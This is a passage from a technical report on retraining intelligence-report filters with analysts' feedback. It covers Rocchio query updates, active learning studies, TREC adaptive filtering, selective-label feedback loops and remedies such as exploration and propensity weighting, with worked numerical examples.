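Suppose an analyst working on the port road requirement opens a report of militiamen collecting money from truck drivers and clicks "useful." The software should save that mark along with the text of the report, the requirement, the version of the criteria then in force, the analyst's name, the date, and the score and position the filter had given the report. The requirement matters most, because an analyst with a question about vaccine supplies could rightly mark the same report "not useful," and a database that held only reports and marks would then contain a contradiction. The score and position show how the report reached the analyst, which engineers need to know when they look for bias in the marks.

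It helps to give analysts a third button for reports they can't judge. *Interactive Learning for Identifying Relevant Tweets to Support Real-time Situational Awareness* (Snyder, Lin and colleagues, 2019) describes a tweet filter that let users choose "Can't Decide" for posts such as one recalling damage from an earlier hurricane. Without that choice, people have to guess, and the filter learns from their guesses. A report that nobody marked should stay unmarked in the database, because the analyst may have found it useless or may have been called away.

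The filter can retrain after each mark the analyst makes or at the end of the shift. *On Interactive Machine Learning and the Potential of Cognitive Feedback* (Michael, Acklin and Scheuerman, 2020), a Naval Research Laboratory discussion paper on tools for defense analysts, describes a loop that does both. The analyst confirms or corrects the model's guesses, and the model learns from the corrections immediately. When the analyst goes off duty, the model trains more thoroughly on everything labeled so far.

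The Navy researchers also note that a unit can pool several analysts' work in one model or fit a separate model to each person. A pooled model has more marks to train on, but it averages the judgments of people who may disagree about relevance as much as the reviewers in the last section did. A personal model avoids that problem but becomes useless when its owner is posted elsewhere. One model per requirement, shared by the analysts who answer it, seems the better compromise.

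The new version then has to beat the old one on labeled reports that neither has trained on, with both allowed to show the same number of reports. Say the test set has 3,000 reports, 60 of them relevant, and each version may show 600. The old version finds 50 relevant reports and the new one finds 53, including six that the old one missed, but it misses three that the old one found. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least as uneven as six to three would turn up about half the time by chance, so the unit needs a larger test set before it can call the new version better. Someone should also read the three reports that only the old version found. If one of them warns of an attack, the unit should keep the old version whatever the recall figures are.

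A newly released version scores reports differently, so a cut-off that hid 2,400 reports a day last week may hide 2,700 this week. Robertson's *Threshold setting and performance optimization in adaptive filtering* treats setting the cut-off and adjusting it after feedback as a complex task in itself, closely tied to the measure used to judge the system. Engineers should keep the old version so that they can switch back, and should run the new one over stored reports, because some that the old version hid may now score high enough to show.

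### Rocchio's method

The classic way to use marks is to change the query. J. Rocchio, who published the method in 1971, treated the query and every document as lists of word weights. After feedback, the query moves toward the documents the user liked and away from the ones the user rejected:

q_new = α·q_old + β·(1/|R|)·Σ d (over d in R) − γ·(1/|N|)·Σ d (over d in N)

Here R is the set of reports marked useful, N is the set marked not useful, and |R| and |N| are the number of reports in each. Dividing each sum by the number of reports in its set gives the average useful report and the average useless one. The constants α, β and γ set the weights of the old query, the useful reports and the useless reports.

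An analyst searches for "militia port road," giving each word a weight of 1. Two of the results are useful. One contains the words militia, road and toll, and the other militia, port and toll. Two more results, both about congestion, contain port, road and traffic, and the analyst rejects them. With α = 1, β = 0.75 and γ = 0.25, the query changes like this:

| Word | Old query | Average useful report | Average useless report | New query |
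|---|---|---|---|---|
| militia | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.75 |
| port | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.125 |
| road | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.125 |
| toll | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| traffic | 0 | 0 | 1 | −0.25 |

For "port," for example, the sum is 1 + 0.75 × 0.5 − 0.25 × 1 = 1.125.

Two new reports arrive, one containing "militia" and "toll," the other "port," "road" and "traffic." A report's score is the sum of the query weights of its words. Under the old query, the militia report scores 1 and the traffic report 2, so the analyst sees the traffic report first. Under the new query, the militia report scores 2.5 and the traffic report still scores 2, so the order reverses. Much of the militia report's increase comes from "toll," a word the analyst never typed.

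Real systems use TF-IDF weights in place of these ones and zeros, and many set negative weights to zero. Engineers choose the constants by judgment, usually giving useful documents more weight than useless ones, because useless documents can be about anything and their average means little. Xu, Yang and colleagues, in *TREC-11 Experiments at CAS-ICT*, instead added up documents without averaging them and counted each irrelevant one 1.8 times as heavily as a relevant one, probably because their test deducted points for irrelevant documents.

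Rocchio's method has one serious weakness for intelligence work, which is that it sums up everything useful in a single average. If the port road requirement covers both roadside tolls and weapons arriving by boat, the average lies between the two, and a report about boats may score worse than it would against a separate query about boats.

### Retraining a classifier

A linear classifier can learn from the same marks. In the last section's example, a report of armed men at a road checkpoint near a market had a total of −1.2, which converts to a 23% probability of being relevant. If the analyst marks it "useful," a common training rule takes the gap between the mark (1 for "useful," 0 for "not useful") and the predicted probability, then moves each weight involved by a small fraction of that gap.

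The gap here is 1 − 0.23 = 0.77. If the fraction is a tenth, the weights for "checkpoint," "road" and "market" and the starting value each rise by 0.077. The report's total rises by about 0.31, to −0.89, and its probability to 29%. If the analyst had marked it "not useful," the gap would have been only −0.23, and the probability would have fallen to 22%. Marks that contradict the filter therefore change it more than marks that confirm it. Marks also affect other reports, so every other report that mentions a market now scores slightly higher.

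The alternative is to discard the old weights and fit new ones to all the marks collected so far. This is steadier, because one odd mark among 2,000 hardly matters, and retraining a linear classifier this way takes seconds. But the filter responds slowly when analysts' needs change, since old marks outnumber new ones. Snyder's team used a compromise for their tweet filter, a small neural network, which they retrained after every ten new marks on those ten and the previous 100. Using only recent marks suits a fast-moving emergency better than a long-running requirement. If one in 12 of the reports shown to analysts is useful, 110 marks include only about nine useful reports, and a rare example from months earlier, such as a single ambush warning, is no longer in the training data.

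### Choosing which reports analysts mark

Marking reports as relevant or irrelevant takes analysts' time, so it helps to ask for the marks that will improve the filter most. In active learning, the software chooses which reports people label. The usual method, uncertainty sampling, picks those whose estimated probability of relevance is closest to 50%. Given reports scored at 2%, 48% and 95%, it would pick the one at 48%. The drawback is that analysts spend their time on borderline reports while the one scored at 95%, which is probably relevant, waits.

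In continuous active learning, the analyst starts with a keyword search or a known relevant document, and the software trains on whatever the analyst marks. It then scores every unread report and shows the highest-scoring batch. The analyst marks that batch, the software retrains on all the marks so far, and the cycle repeats. Analysts therefore train the filter while reading the reports they most likely need, with no separate labeling stage.

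Cormack and Grossman's *Evaluation of Machine-Learning Protocols for Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery* (2014) compared these two methods with training on randomly chosen documents. It used eight legal search tasks, four from a public research exercise and four from real legal matters, in collections of roughly 290,000 to 1.1 million documents. Between 0.25% and 3.92% of the documents were relevant, depending on the task. Each method used the same learning software and worked in batches of 1,000 documents.

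When a method selected a document for review, the program looked up an earlier reviewer's decision, mistakes included, so nobody read documents during the test. The test measured recall against a separate, more careful set of judgments. The table shows how many thousands of documents a reviewer would have had to read to reach 75% recall, including those read for training.

| Task | Relevant share | Highest-scored first | Least certain first | Random |
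|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepaid commodity deals | 0.34% | 6 | 7 | 56 |
| Deals under an accounting rule | 1.31% | 11 | 12 | 26 |
| Financial forecasts | 0.25% | 6 | 6 | 99 |
| Football and gambling | 1.22% | 11 | 13 | 35 |
| Legal matter A | 0.36% | 11 | 12 | 85 |
| Legal matter B | 1.52% | 8 | 10 | 20 |
| Legal matter C | 0.48% | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| Legal matter D | 3.92% | 18 | 18 | 37 |

Random training did worse than continuous active learning every time, and the gap was widest where relevant documents were rarest, because a random sample contained too few of them for the classifier to learn much. Uncertainty sampling came close to continuous active learning, but the table overstates its performance. Both rival methods train first and then produce a list for review, and the figures assume that someone stopped the training at the ideal moment, which nobody could have known at the time. On the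 prepaid deals, stopping uncertainty sampling after 2,000 training documents instead of 5,000 raised the number of documents to be read from 7,000 to 237,000.

The choice of the first 1,000 documents also mattered. They normally came from a keyword search. When Cormack and Grossman drew them at random for the financial forecasts task, only two were relevant, and continuous active learning then needed 637,000 documents instead of 6,000 to reach 75% recall. A unit starting a filter for a rare kind of event should therefore search for examples first. The keyword searches in the test were crude (in one, only 2% of the results were relevant), but they still gave the software enough examples to start from.

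Two features of the design limit how far its results apply to a military unit. The simulated reviewer always gave the same answer about the same document, which tired analysts do not. Reviewers in a lawsuit also work through a fixed set of documents until they decide they have enough, while incident reports keep arriving and analysts stop reading when their shift ends. But the share of relevant documents is low, much as it is in an intelligence unit, and that share probably determines which method works better. An older comparison by Lewis and Gale also found that asking about documents whose relevance is uncertain generally works better where relevant documents are common, and that asking about those most likely to be relevant works well where relevant documents are rare.

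Later tests supported the method but also found a way it can fail. In *Autonomy and Reliability of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review*, Cormack and Grossman (2015) simplified the method so that it starts from a single relevant document. In each round, the software picked 100 random documents and treated them as irrelevant for training, because nearly all of them would be. The first batch for review was one document, and each later batch was about 10% larger than the last. They tested this version on the eight legal tasks, 103 subjects in a collection of 804,401 Reuters news stories, and 100 topics from two research exercises. On most topics, it did as well as or better than the earlier version and other methods.

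Starting the filter with a description of the topic, written as if it were a document, worked about as well as starting with one real example. An intelligence unit could therefore start a filter with the text of the requirement itself.

On a few topics, however, the software found almost nothing beyond its starting document. Cormack and Grossman argue that a user would notice such a failure immediately and start again with another document. A lawyer probably would, because lawyers usually have some idea of what should be in the files, but an analyst who sees two relevant reports in a month may conclude that the militia has been quiet.

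By 2016 people were competing directly against the automatic method in public tests. *Automatic and Semi-Automatic Document Selection for Technology-Assisted Review* (Grossman, Cormack and Roegiest, 2017) reports that the automatic method scored 0.71, while two efforts in which people helped choose the documents scored 0.67 and 0.51. The score is the precision after reading as many documents as there are relevant ones, where precision and recall are equal. The paper also examines whether other differences between the efforts confounded the result, so the gap between 0.71 and 0.67 is only weak evidence that human help does harm. Still, the automatic method seems hard to beat.

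### Learning from a stream

The closest public test to sorting incoming reports is more than 20 years old. The Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology organizes, ran a filtering track up to 2002. Its main task, adaptive filtering, gave each system a topic and a stream of news stories in date order. The system had to show or withhold each story on arrival, and could not revise that decision later. It received relevance judgments only for the stories it showed, and only where a judgment existed.

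Robertson and Soboroff (2002), in *The TREC 2002 Filtering Track Report*, describe the final year. The systems received three relevant examples per topic and then worked through more than ten months of Reuters stories, about 720,000 in all. One of the two measures gave two points for each relevant story shown and took away one for each irrelevant story:

U = 2R − N

A system that showed ten stories scored 8 − 6 = 2 if four were relevant and 6 − 7 = −1 if only three were. Under this measure, showing a story with probability p of being relevant adds 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 points on average. This is positive only when p is above one third, so a system should show those stories and withhold the rest.

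A cut-off of one third is very high for intelligence work. Under the earlier rule, p > c/m, it implies that missing a relevant story is three times as bad as reading one, whereas the staff in the earlier example set the ratio at 100. A filter tuned to the TREC measure would have hidden the checkpoint report, with its 23% probability. The track's results are more useful as evidence about learning from feedback than as a guide to what a unit should hide.

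Early systems did badly in a 1999 test, in which they started with a written topic and no examples and filtered about three years of Financial Times articles. One measure gave three points for a relevant article and took away two for an irrelevant one, so showing an article gained points on average only if it had more than a 40% chance of being relevant. Hull and Robertson report in *The TREC-8 Filtering Track Final Report* that no system beat the score for showing nothing. The best run came close by showing an average of only 3.5 articles per topic. Another system found more relevant articles than the best run (180 against 57) with higher precision (36% against 32%), but it scored lower because each additional article loses points on average when precision is below 40%. Engineers who tune a filter to a measure like this may end up with one that shows analysts almost nothing.

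The results by year were more encouraging. Every system lost points in 1992, while it was still adjusting its cut-off, but six runs scored better in both 1993 and 1994 than they would have by showing nothing. The most successful systems updated after every one or two articles they showed. Systems that waited to update in large batches had much more trouble learning in the first year.

By 2002 most adaptive systems scored better than a system that showed the user nothing. They also did about as well as non-adaptive systems that were given a large set of labeled stories in advance. Robertson and Soboroff infer that the adaptive systems were probably better by the end of the period. This is good evidence that regular feedback can make up for a unit starting with few labeled reports.

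The scores were still modest. Xu and colleagues at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who used a version of Rocchio's method, had some of the strongest results. On a scale where a filter that shows nothing scores 0.333 and a perfect filter scores 1, they averaged 0.475 on 50 topics written by human assessors, about a fifth of the way from the lower score to the higher. On 50 more topics, made by combining pairs of Reuters subject categories, they averaged 0.335, barely more than a filter that shows nothing. Robertson and Soboroff doubted that the combined topics were a fair test. One possible problem was that Reuters editors had to give each story one category and added a second only when it seemed necessary, which would have made the labels inconsistent.

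The Chinese team also had to decide how to treat stories they had shown that nobody had judged, much as a unit must with reports that analysts open and don't mark. They considered ignoring these stories or guessing the relevance of each from its resemblance to known examples. They settled on treating the ones that matched the topic poorly as irrelevant, but gave them less weight than real rejections. The team warned that this would badly hurt a system's performance where many relevant stories remained unjudged. Leaving unmarked reports out of the training data is safer for an intelligence unit, because a missed report can do far more harm than two minutes wasted on an irrelevant one.

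### How much feedback a filter needs

A few dozen marks from a user can visibly change a filter's results. *Feedback-Based Social Media Filtering Tool for Improved Situational Awareness* (Thornton, DeAngelus and Miller, 2016) describes a prototype from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a research center that works for the Department of Defense. The tool was meant to help emergency services find useful posts during a disaster. The user runs a keyword search and marks results as relevant or irrelevant. The tool then trains a new classifier and re-ranks the list. The classifier uses single words, short phrases, topics, parts of speech and the length of the post.

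The laboratory tested the method on tweets from 2009, using labels in place of a user's marks. One of the five tasks was to find first-hand accounts of power cuts among tweets that also included complaints about a car's power steering. The other four were to find tweets from people describing their own fever, headache, chills or nausea. The researchers measured how well relevant tweets ranked above irrelevant ones, on a scale where 0.5 is random order and 1 is perfect. The full method averaged 0.84, while word counts alone averaged 0.79. Most of the improvement came with the first 20 marks of each kind, and scores began to level off after 40.

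If 8% of search results are relevant and an analyst spends two minutes on each report, collecting even 20 relevant marks would take about eight hours. Irrelevant marks are always plentiful. Snyder and colleagues warn that a filter trained only on irrelevant tweets, as it might be in a quiet period, will be poor at recognizing relevant ones when a disaster comes. They planned to let users supply made-up or historical examples in advance, and a unit could do the same with reports of past attacks.

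Thornton's team tested the working tool itself only informally. Snyder's group tested theirs in simulations and then with first responders. In the simulations, which used tweets about a wildfire, a bombing and a train crash, the filter needed roughly 190 to 230 labels to reach its average F1 score, a measure that weights precision and recall equally. The averages ranged from 0.64 for the bombing to 0.88 for the crash. Two pairs of first responders then each spent an hour training a filter from scratch on old tweets, which the system replayed as if they were arriving live.

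The first pair worked on the 2017 Las Vegas shooting and said they trusted the filter after correcting about 200 labels. The second pair worked on that year's wildfires in northern California and were satisfied after about 67. Both pairs found useful information, including where to give blood for the victims, and asked to use the tool in their operations center. But the first pair had only 317 tweets, so they had labeled nearly two-thirds of them by the time they trusted the filter. The second pair had labeled about 15% of 445. Nobody measured what either filter missed, and there were only four participants, who already used an earlier version of the tool and so were probably inclined to like it.

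The tool's progress bar shows an estimated F1 score based only on the number of labels, x. The formula, 0.09 × ln(x) + 0.22, comes from a curve fitted to the simulation on one Colorado wildfire. After 200 labels the bar shows 0.70 for any user and any event, even if the user clicked at random. A unit that wants to tell its analysts how well their filter works should test it on labeled reports and display that result, even if the figure is rough.

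More marks from analysts do not always improve the filter. Michael and colleagues point out that a model trained step by step on whatever the analyst is working on can fit that material too closely. In their example, a tool for tracing shorelines on aerial images was given three images of a lake with the water at about the same level. In a fourth image, where the water had receded, it put the shoreline in the wrong place and underestimated its uncertainty. A report filter could make the same mistake after a month in which every useful report concerned one militia. Correcting a model that is often wrong can also take longer than working without it, and the Navy researchers suggest asking analysts, as they work, whether the workload is too light, too heavy or about right.

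### Feedback to a language model

When a large language model applies written criteria to reports, the easiest way to use analysts' marks is to revise the criteria, because the model has no short list of word weights for engineers to adjust. Someone gathers the reports on which the model's judgments differed from the analysts' and looks for a pattern. If analysts keep rejecting reports of police checkpoints on the port road, the owner of the requirement can add a line excluding government checkpoints unless an armed group attacks them. One such sentence may have as much effect as dozens of marks, and anyone can read it and object.

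The gain that Zabaleta and Lin measured came from writing good initial instructions, and later revisions may add much less. Small gains are also hard to detect, because the model's answers vary from run to run. If a unit rewrites a rule and 8% of decisions change, it can't assume the rewrite had any effect, because Figalová and colleagues saw about as many change when they repeated a run with identical instructions. The unit should run the old and new instructions several times each on the same labeled reports and compare the averages.

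Marked reports can also go into the prompt as examples, with the analyst's decision and a short reason. The software can choose examples for each incoming report by using embeddings to find the most similar reports that analysts have already marked. A new mark then takes effect from the next report, without any training. Examples suit distinctions that people recognize more easily than they can define, such as the difference between a militia's toll point and villagers collecting money to repair the road. But they make every prompt longer and slower to process, and the model may copy one too literally. Running the test reports with and without examples would show whether they are worth including.

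Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further on marked reports. The small model that Yamoah and colleagues fine-tuned gave consistent answers, which makes two versions much easier to compare. But its high recall measured agreement with one coder's past decisions, and a model that reproduces a coder's decisions well will reproduce the coder's mistakes too. Fine-tuning also needs more marks and computing power than the other methods, and the unit may have to repeat it when the requirement changes.

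For a requirement that lasts for months, a unit could start with a language model and add a simple classifier once analysts have made a couple of thousand marks. The classifier is quick enough to retrain several times a day. It can use the language model's judgment as an input alongside the words of the report, and training on the marks then determines how much weight that judgment gets.

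## How feedback can make the filter worse

All of these retraining methods learn from reports that analysts have seen, so when the filter hides a report, it also keeps that report out of its own training data. Analysts can correct the filter for showing an irrelevant report by marking it "not useful", and the next version scores similar reports lower. But nobody reads or marks a relevant report that the filter has hidden, so the next version makes the same mistake.

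### Why a hidden report stays hidden

Suppose an armed group near the port road has always buried its bombs, and a unit has trained a filter on two years of reports about them. The group then starts flying explosives to its members by small drone. A farmer tells a patrol that a drone left a package in a field, and the patrol reports it. The word "drone" doesn't affect the score because it never appeared in the training reports. "Package" lowers the score by 0.8 and "field" by 0.6, since both appear mostly in reports about food aid and farming. This brings the score from its starting value of −3.5 down to −4.9, which converts to a probability of 0.7%. The cut-off is 1%, so the filter hides the report.

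Retraining can make this worse. The filter still shows some reports about food packages, and analysts reject them. If retraining on those rejections lowers the weight of "package" from −0.8 to −1.0, the drone report's probability falls to 0.6%, even though no analyst has read a report about a drone.

Suppose the filter discards 1,000 reports a day, ten of them about drone deliveries. If nobody reads the discarded reports, the filter learns nothing from them, even if the unit retrains it every night for a year. An analyst could read a random 2% of them, or 20 reports, in about 40 minutes a day. The analyst would find one report about a drone delivery every five days on average, or about ten of the 500 discarded over 50 days. The analyst would have a 36% chance of finding none in the first five days, and would need 15 days to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

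The unit does not have to wait for all ten. Finding the first example is the slow part, but an analyst who has one can search the stored reports for "drone" and similar words, and may have dozens of examples by the end of the day.

The unit's records may also mislead it. As the group switches from buried bombs to drones, analysts see fewer relevant reports, so a chart of their marks would make the group look less active. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026), a paper on testing models with incomplete data, notes that hidden labels can look like a real change in the world.

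Researchers call this the selective labels problem. It also occurs in lending, where a bank learns whether people repay only if it gave them a loan. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove that retraining only on accepted cases can move a model as far from the right one as its settings allow, even if the world never changes. In their example, 90% of applicants are of one kind, 10% are of another, and all of them would repay. The lender's very simple model can favor the smaller group or treat the two alike, but it cannot rate both highly. The lender gives loans only to the smaller group and all of them repay, so retraining makes the model favor that group as strongly as it can. Its estimate for the other 90% falls, although none of them has failed to repay. Real filters are more flexible, so the example proves that the fault can be severe,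 not that it usually is.

### Feedback loops in policing and recommendations

Software that sends police patrols where it predicts crime has a similar problem, because patrols find crime only where they go. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with an urn of colored balls, one color for each of two areas. Each day an officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the area of that color. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of the same color goes into the urn. When the chance of finding a crime is 10% in one area and 11% in the other, the model eventually sends every patrol to the second area.

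The researchers also ran the model with figures for drug use in Oakland, California. The two areas with the most recorded incidents had an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 incidents a day, so the first should have received 56.7% of patrols, but in the model it ended up with all of them.

Calls from residents reduce the problem but don't remove it. They help because they don't depend on where the police are. If the crime rates in two areas are 10% and 30%, and the software gives equal weight to residents' calls and to crimes that patrols find, the paper's formula gives the quieter area about 18% of patrols, although it has 25% of the crime. An intelligence unit's equivalent of a resident's call is a relevant report that reaches an analyst by a route other than the filter, such as a keyword search or a tip from a neighboring unit. These reports are valuable training examples, and the unit should record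 how each one arrived.

The policing model is more prone to runaway feedback than a well-designed filter because its urn counts crimes found but not patrols that found nothing. A filter trained on both "useful" and "not useful" marks can learn that 10% of one kind of report and 11% of another are useful, and it will score them about the same. A system that counts only "useful" marks or clicks can't learn these rates. But keeping both kinds of mark doesn't help with kinds of report that the filter never shows.

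Online shops and video sites have the same loop, since people can click only on what the site recommends. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) describes how popular items become more dominant with each update while obscure ones stay obscure. For their systematic review, *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Stoecker, Bayer and Weber (2025) screened 347 papers for remedies tested on a system that kept retraining, and kept only 24. They cite an earlier survey in which 115 of 127 studies tested their methods on stored data without ever updating the model. They also cite simulations in which a remedy worked at first but failed after many rounds of retraining.

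The same mechanism applies to report triage, but the size of the effect may differ. A shopping site has millions of users who influence one another's recommendations, while an intelligence unit has a few analysts and written criteria. A unit that wants to try a remedy should test it by replaying several months of fully labeled reports, retraining the model along the way as it would in real use, because a single round of testing could miss a fault that builds up slowly.

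### Marks that don't mean what the filter takes them to mean

Even on reports that analysts do see, a mark may not reflect relevance. Suppose five sources report the same ambush, and the filter gives each report a 60% chance of being relevant. The analyst marks the first report "useful" and the other four "not useful" because they add nothing new. Under the training rule described earlier, the "useful" mark raises the weights of the ambush words in proportion to a gap of 0.4, and each of the other four marks lowers them in proportion to a gap of roughly 0.6. The filter ends up scoring ambushes lower than before, and the more sources confirm an event, the larger the drop. Analysts may also mark a relevant report "not useful" because it arrived too late to use, which lowers the weights in the same way.

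A run of "not useful" marks on reports that closely resemble one just marked "useful" suggests that analysts are rejecting repeats, which the model may misread as a lack of interest in the topic. Separate buttons for "off topic," "already known" and "too late" solve most of the problem if only "off topic" counts against relevance. The form then takes slightly longer to fill in, and hurried analysts may still press whichever button is nearest.

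An analyst's silence is even harder to interpret, and some systems take it as agreement. In the shoreline-tracing tool described by Michael and colleagues, the analyst confirms a point by leaving it where the software put it. In a report queue, treating silence as agreement would label every unread report near the top "useful", while treating it as rejection would label those reports "not useful". Engineers can spot either error by checking whether the number of training examples with one label jumps on analysts' busiest days. Leaving unmarked reports out of the training data, as recommended earlier, avoids both errors but leaves fewer examples.

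Analysts also read from the top of the list, so most of their marks go to reports that already score highly. A unit can measure this effect by moving a few randomly chosen reports from the bottom of the queue to the top each day. If analysts mark 90% of the moved reports but only 10% of those left at the bottom, position largely determines which reports the filter learns from. Moving reports takes a little of the analysts' reading time, and the unit can later use the two percentages to weight the marks.

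Some analysts can make many more marks than others. If one analyst makes 600 of a unit's 1,000 marks and four others make 100 each, the filter mostly learns that analyst's habits. Counting each of the first analyst's marks as a third and each of the others' as two gives all five equal influence. But it also makes an occasional user's mistakes count six times as much as the busiest analyst's, so a limit on the weights is sensible.

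When two teams share a filter, each team's feedback can make it worse for the other. For example, a team following vaccine supplies rejects reports of militia tolls, which the port road team needs. If the vaccine team marks many reports in one month, the filter ranks toll reports lower for both teams. When this happens, the share of reports that one team finds useful falls after a surge of marks from the other. Using a separate model for each requirement prevents this but leaves each model with fewer marks. If 2,000 marks are divided evenly among ten requirements, each model gets 200, of which only about 17 are "useful" if one report in 12 is. That is slightly fewer than the 20 relevant examples that produced most of the gain in the MIT Lincoln Laboratory test.

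Analysts who see the filter's score before they mark a report may defer to it. The filter then trains on marks that its own scores have influenced, and appears more accurate with every version. Hiding the score on a random tenth of reports until the analyst has marked them would reveal this. If marks match the scores much more often when analysts can see them, the unit should hide the score on every report used for training. The inconvenience is small, although analysts may work more slowly without the score.

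### JP Morgan's test of unreliable users

In *Some people aren't worth listening to*, Lockhart, Assefa and colleagues (2020) at the bank JP Morgan simulated a classifier that sorts documents for a team of five, to test how much damage unreliable feedback does. They used two collections of documents, one of 2,335 emails from four online discussion groups (on medicine, computer graphics, space and Middle East politics) and one of about 6,100 Reuters news stories in ten categories.

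The researchers split each collection into ten batches and trained the classifier on the first. The classifier then labeled each new batch, and every document went to one randomly chosen user, who supplied a label for retraining. They repeated the process 100 times and measured accuracy at each stage.

A reliable user always gave the right label, and a noisy user chose one at random. A confused user made the same mistakes every time. For example, the confused user labeled every medical email "graphics" and every email about space "Middle East politics."

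One noisy user among five did hardly any harm, but four clearly reduced accuracy on the news stories. One confused user among four reliable ones did so much damage on both collections that the researchers didn't test more than one.

The confused user does more damage than the noisy user despite adding fewer wrong labels. On the emails, a noisy user is wrong about three-quarters of the time, which makes about 15% of the team's labels wrong. A confused user is wrong about half the time, which makes about 10% wrong. The confused user probably does more damage because those errors all train the model toward the same false rule, while random errors are spread over all the categories and partly cancel out. A unit should therefore worry more about a newcomer who has misread the requirement and rejects every report of a roadside toll than about careless clicking.

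The researchers' remedy was to give each user a trust score, the share of the user's labels that matched the classifier's. Against noisy users, the system accepted everyone's labels for three rounds and then ignored anyone who scored below 0.3. Against the confused user, it ignored anyone who scored below the team's average from the start. On the news stories, the second rule did as well as a classifier that had been given information about who was reliable. On the emails, it helped less and occasionally did worse than accepting everyone's labels. Lockhart and colleagues suspect that the classifier's early mistakes lowered reliable users' trust scores, so the system ignored their corrections.

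That danger is greater in intelligence work. An analyst who recognizes the importance of drone deliveries will disagree with a filter trained on reports of buried bombs, and a trust score based on agreement would discount the feedback the unit most needs. Raw agreement is also a poor test here because useful reports are rare.

It is safer to give every analyst some of the same reports and have the owner of the requirement settle disagreements. Marks from an analyst who is often wrong can then count for less until the cause is clear. This takes more reading, but it may show that the analyst only needs a better explanation, which Lockhart and colleagues suggest offering. The experiment used simulated people and simple sorting tasks, so its ranking of the dangers applies to real triage better than its effect sizes do.

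### Showing analysts some low-scoring reports

None of these remedies helps with the drone reports, because nobody has marked them. To get them marked, the unit has to show analysts some reports that the filter would otherwise hide. Computer scientists call this exploration, and they call showing only the highest-scoring reports exploitation.

Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, simulated an insurer that investigates one claim at a time. Each claim had two characteristics, scored from 0 to 1, which contributed equally to the chance of fraud. When the insurer always chose the most suspicious claim, every claim it picked had the top score on both characteristics. It could therefore learn their combined effect but not how much each contributed, and after 1,000 investigations its estimates had settled on wrong values. When it chose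 at random, giving more suspicious claims a better chance, it learned the right values. Similarly, if every report a filter shows analysts mentions both a militia and a checkpoint, the filter can't learn from their feedback how much each one matters.

The choice of low-scoring reports matters. Uncertainty sampling would miss the drone reports, because the filter is confidently wrong about them. Methods that favor high scores can also neglect the bottom of the list. In another of the insurance simulations, a method called Thompson sampling quickly learned about the claims most likely to be fraudulent but still judged the least likely ones poorly after 1,000 investigations. Shuffling the reports that are already above the cut-off doesn't help either. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026), a theoretical paper about AI systems that choose which actions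 to carry out, makes this point about randomizing only among accepted options and recommends a guaranteed minimum chance for every option. Without one, a low-scoring option may be suppressed, "its outcome never observed, and the score never corrected."

Customs inspection is probably the closest tested parallel to report triage. According to *Active Learning for Human-in-the-Loop Customs Inspection* (Kim, Mai and colleagues, 2020), most customs offices inspect perhaps 1–5% of imports and learn whether a shipment was fraudulent only if they inspect it. Many offices already inspect some shipments at random. The paper tested inspection strategies by replaying several years of import records from three African countries. A strategy that spent most inspections on likely frauds and some on uncertain, varied shipments brought in less revenue at first, but eventually did better than inspecting only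 likely frauds because fraud changed over time.

A test on credit card fraud suggests the opposite. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Carcillo, Le Borgne and colleagues, 2018) used 12 million transactions over 60 days, with investigators able to check 100 a day. Choosing five of the 100 at random gave significantly worse results than checking the 100 riskiest.

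The amount of exploration may explain much of that result. About 0.2% of the transactions were fraudulent, so five random checks a day would find one fraud every 100 days on average, and the test lasted only 60 days. If an analyst reads n random reports a day and a share p of them are of the new kind, the average wait for the first is 1/(n × p) days. For the drone deliveries, that is 1/(20 × 0.01), or five days. A unit can use this formula to decide whether exploration is worth the effort. If the new reports were ten times rarer, the wait would be 50 days, and the unit might do better to search for specific kinds of event it fears missing.

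Carcillo and colleagues had more success with a method that required no extra checking. Each day they added 1,000 random unchecked transactions to the training data and labeled them all genuine, which raised precision by 5.84%. Only about two of the 1,000 would have been fraudulent, and investigators were finding enough other frauds to outweigh them. For the drone deliveries, the same method would make the filter worse. A thousand discarded reports include ten about drones, and with no correctly marked examples to outweigh them, the filter would learn that drone reports are irrelevant.

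Exploration also uses up reading time. Suppose the 20 random reports replace the bottom 20 in the analysts' queue, which each had a 4% chance of being relevant. On average, the unit loses 0.8 relevant reports a day from the queue and finds 0.2 among the random ones, a net loss of 0.6 a day, or 30 over 50 days. If the filter then learns to show most of the ten drone reports that arrive each day, the unit makes up the loss within a week. If there is nothing new to find, the loss continues for as long as the exploration does. The commander should decide how much of this loss to accept to reduce the risk of missing new kinds of relevant reports.

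The random reports should look like any others in the queue. Analysts should know that some are there, but if each one is marked as rejected by the filter, they may dismiss it too quickly.

### Weighting marks by the chance of being shown

Exploration changes the mix of reports that analysts mark, and the filter may need to allow for that. The usual method, propensity weighting, multiplies the weight of each mark by 1 divided by the chance that the report was shown. A mark on a report above the cut-off counts once, because the report was certain to be shown, while a mark on a discarded report with a 2% chance of being shown counts 50 times. The one drone report that the analyst finds in five days therefore represents all 50 that arrived in that time. The same method corrects for position in the list. If analysts mark 10% of reports near the bottom, each of those marks counts ten times.

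Ensign and colleagues tested a version that drops records instead of weighting them. If patrols go to one area 90% of the time, the software ignores 90% of the crimes they find there and 10% of those they find in the other area. In the Oakland simulations, this brought the patrols close to the right shares. But with a 90/10 split and equal crime rates, the software discards 82% of the records. A unit with few useful marks would have too few left.

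Weighting keeps all the marks but makes the filter sensitive to a few of them, because one wrong click on a random report counts as 50. Engineers often cap the weights, perhaps at ten, which makes the filter steadier but leaves it somewhat biased toward what it already shows. Weighting may also matter less than exploration. Revelas and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, an insurer can update its estimates in the usual way, without weights, even though it did not choose the claims at random. One of those assumptions is that the model has the right form, which is unlikely for a filter that adds up word weights.

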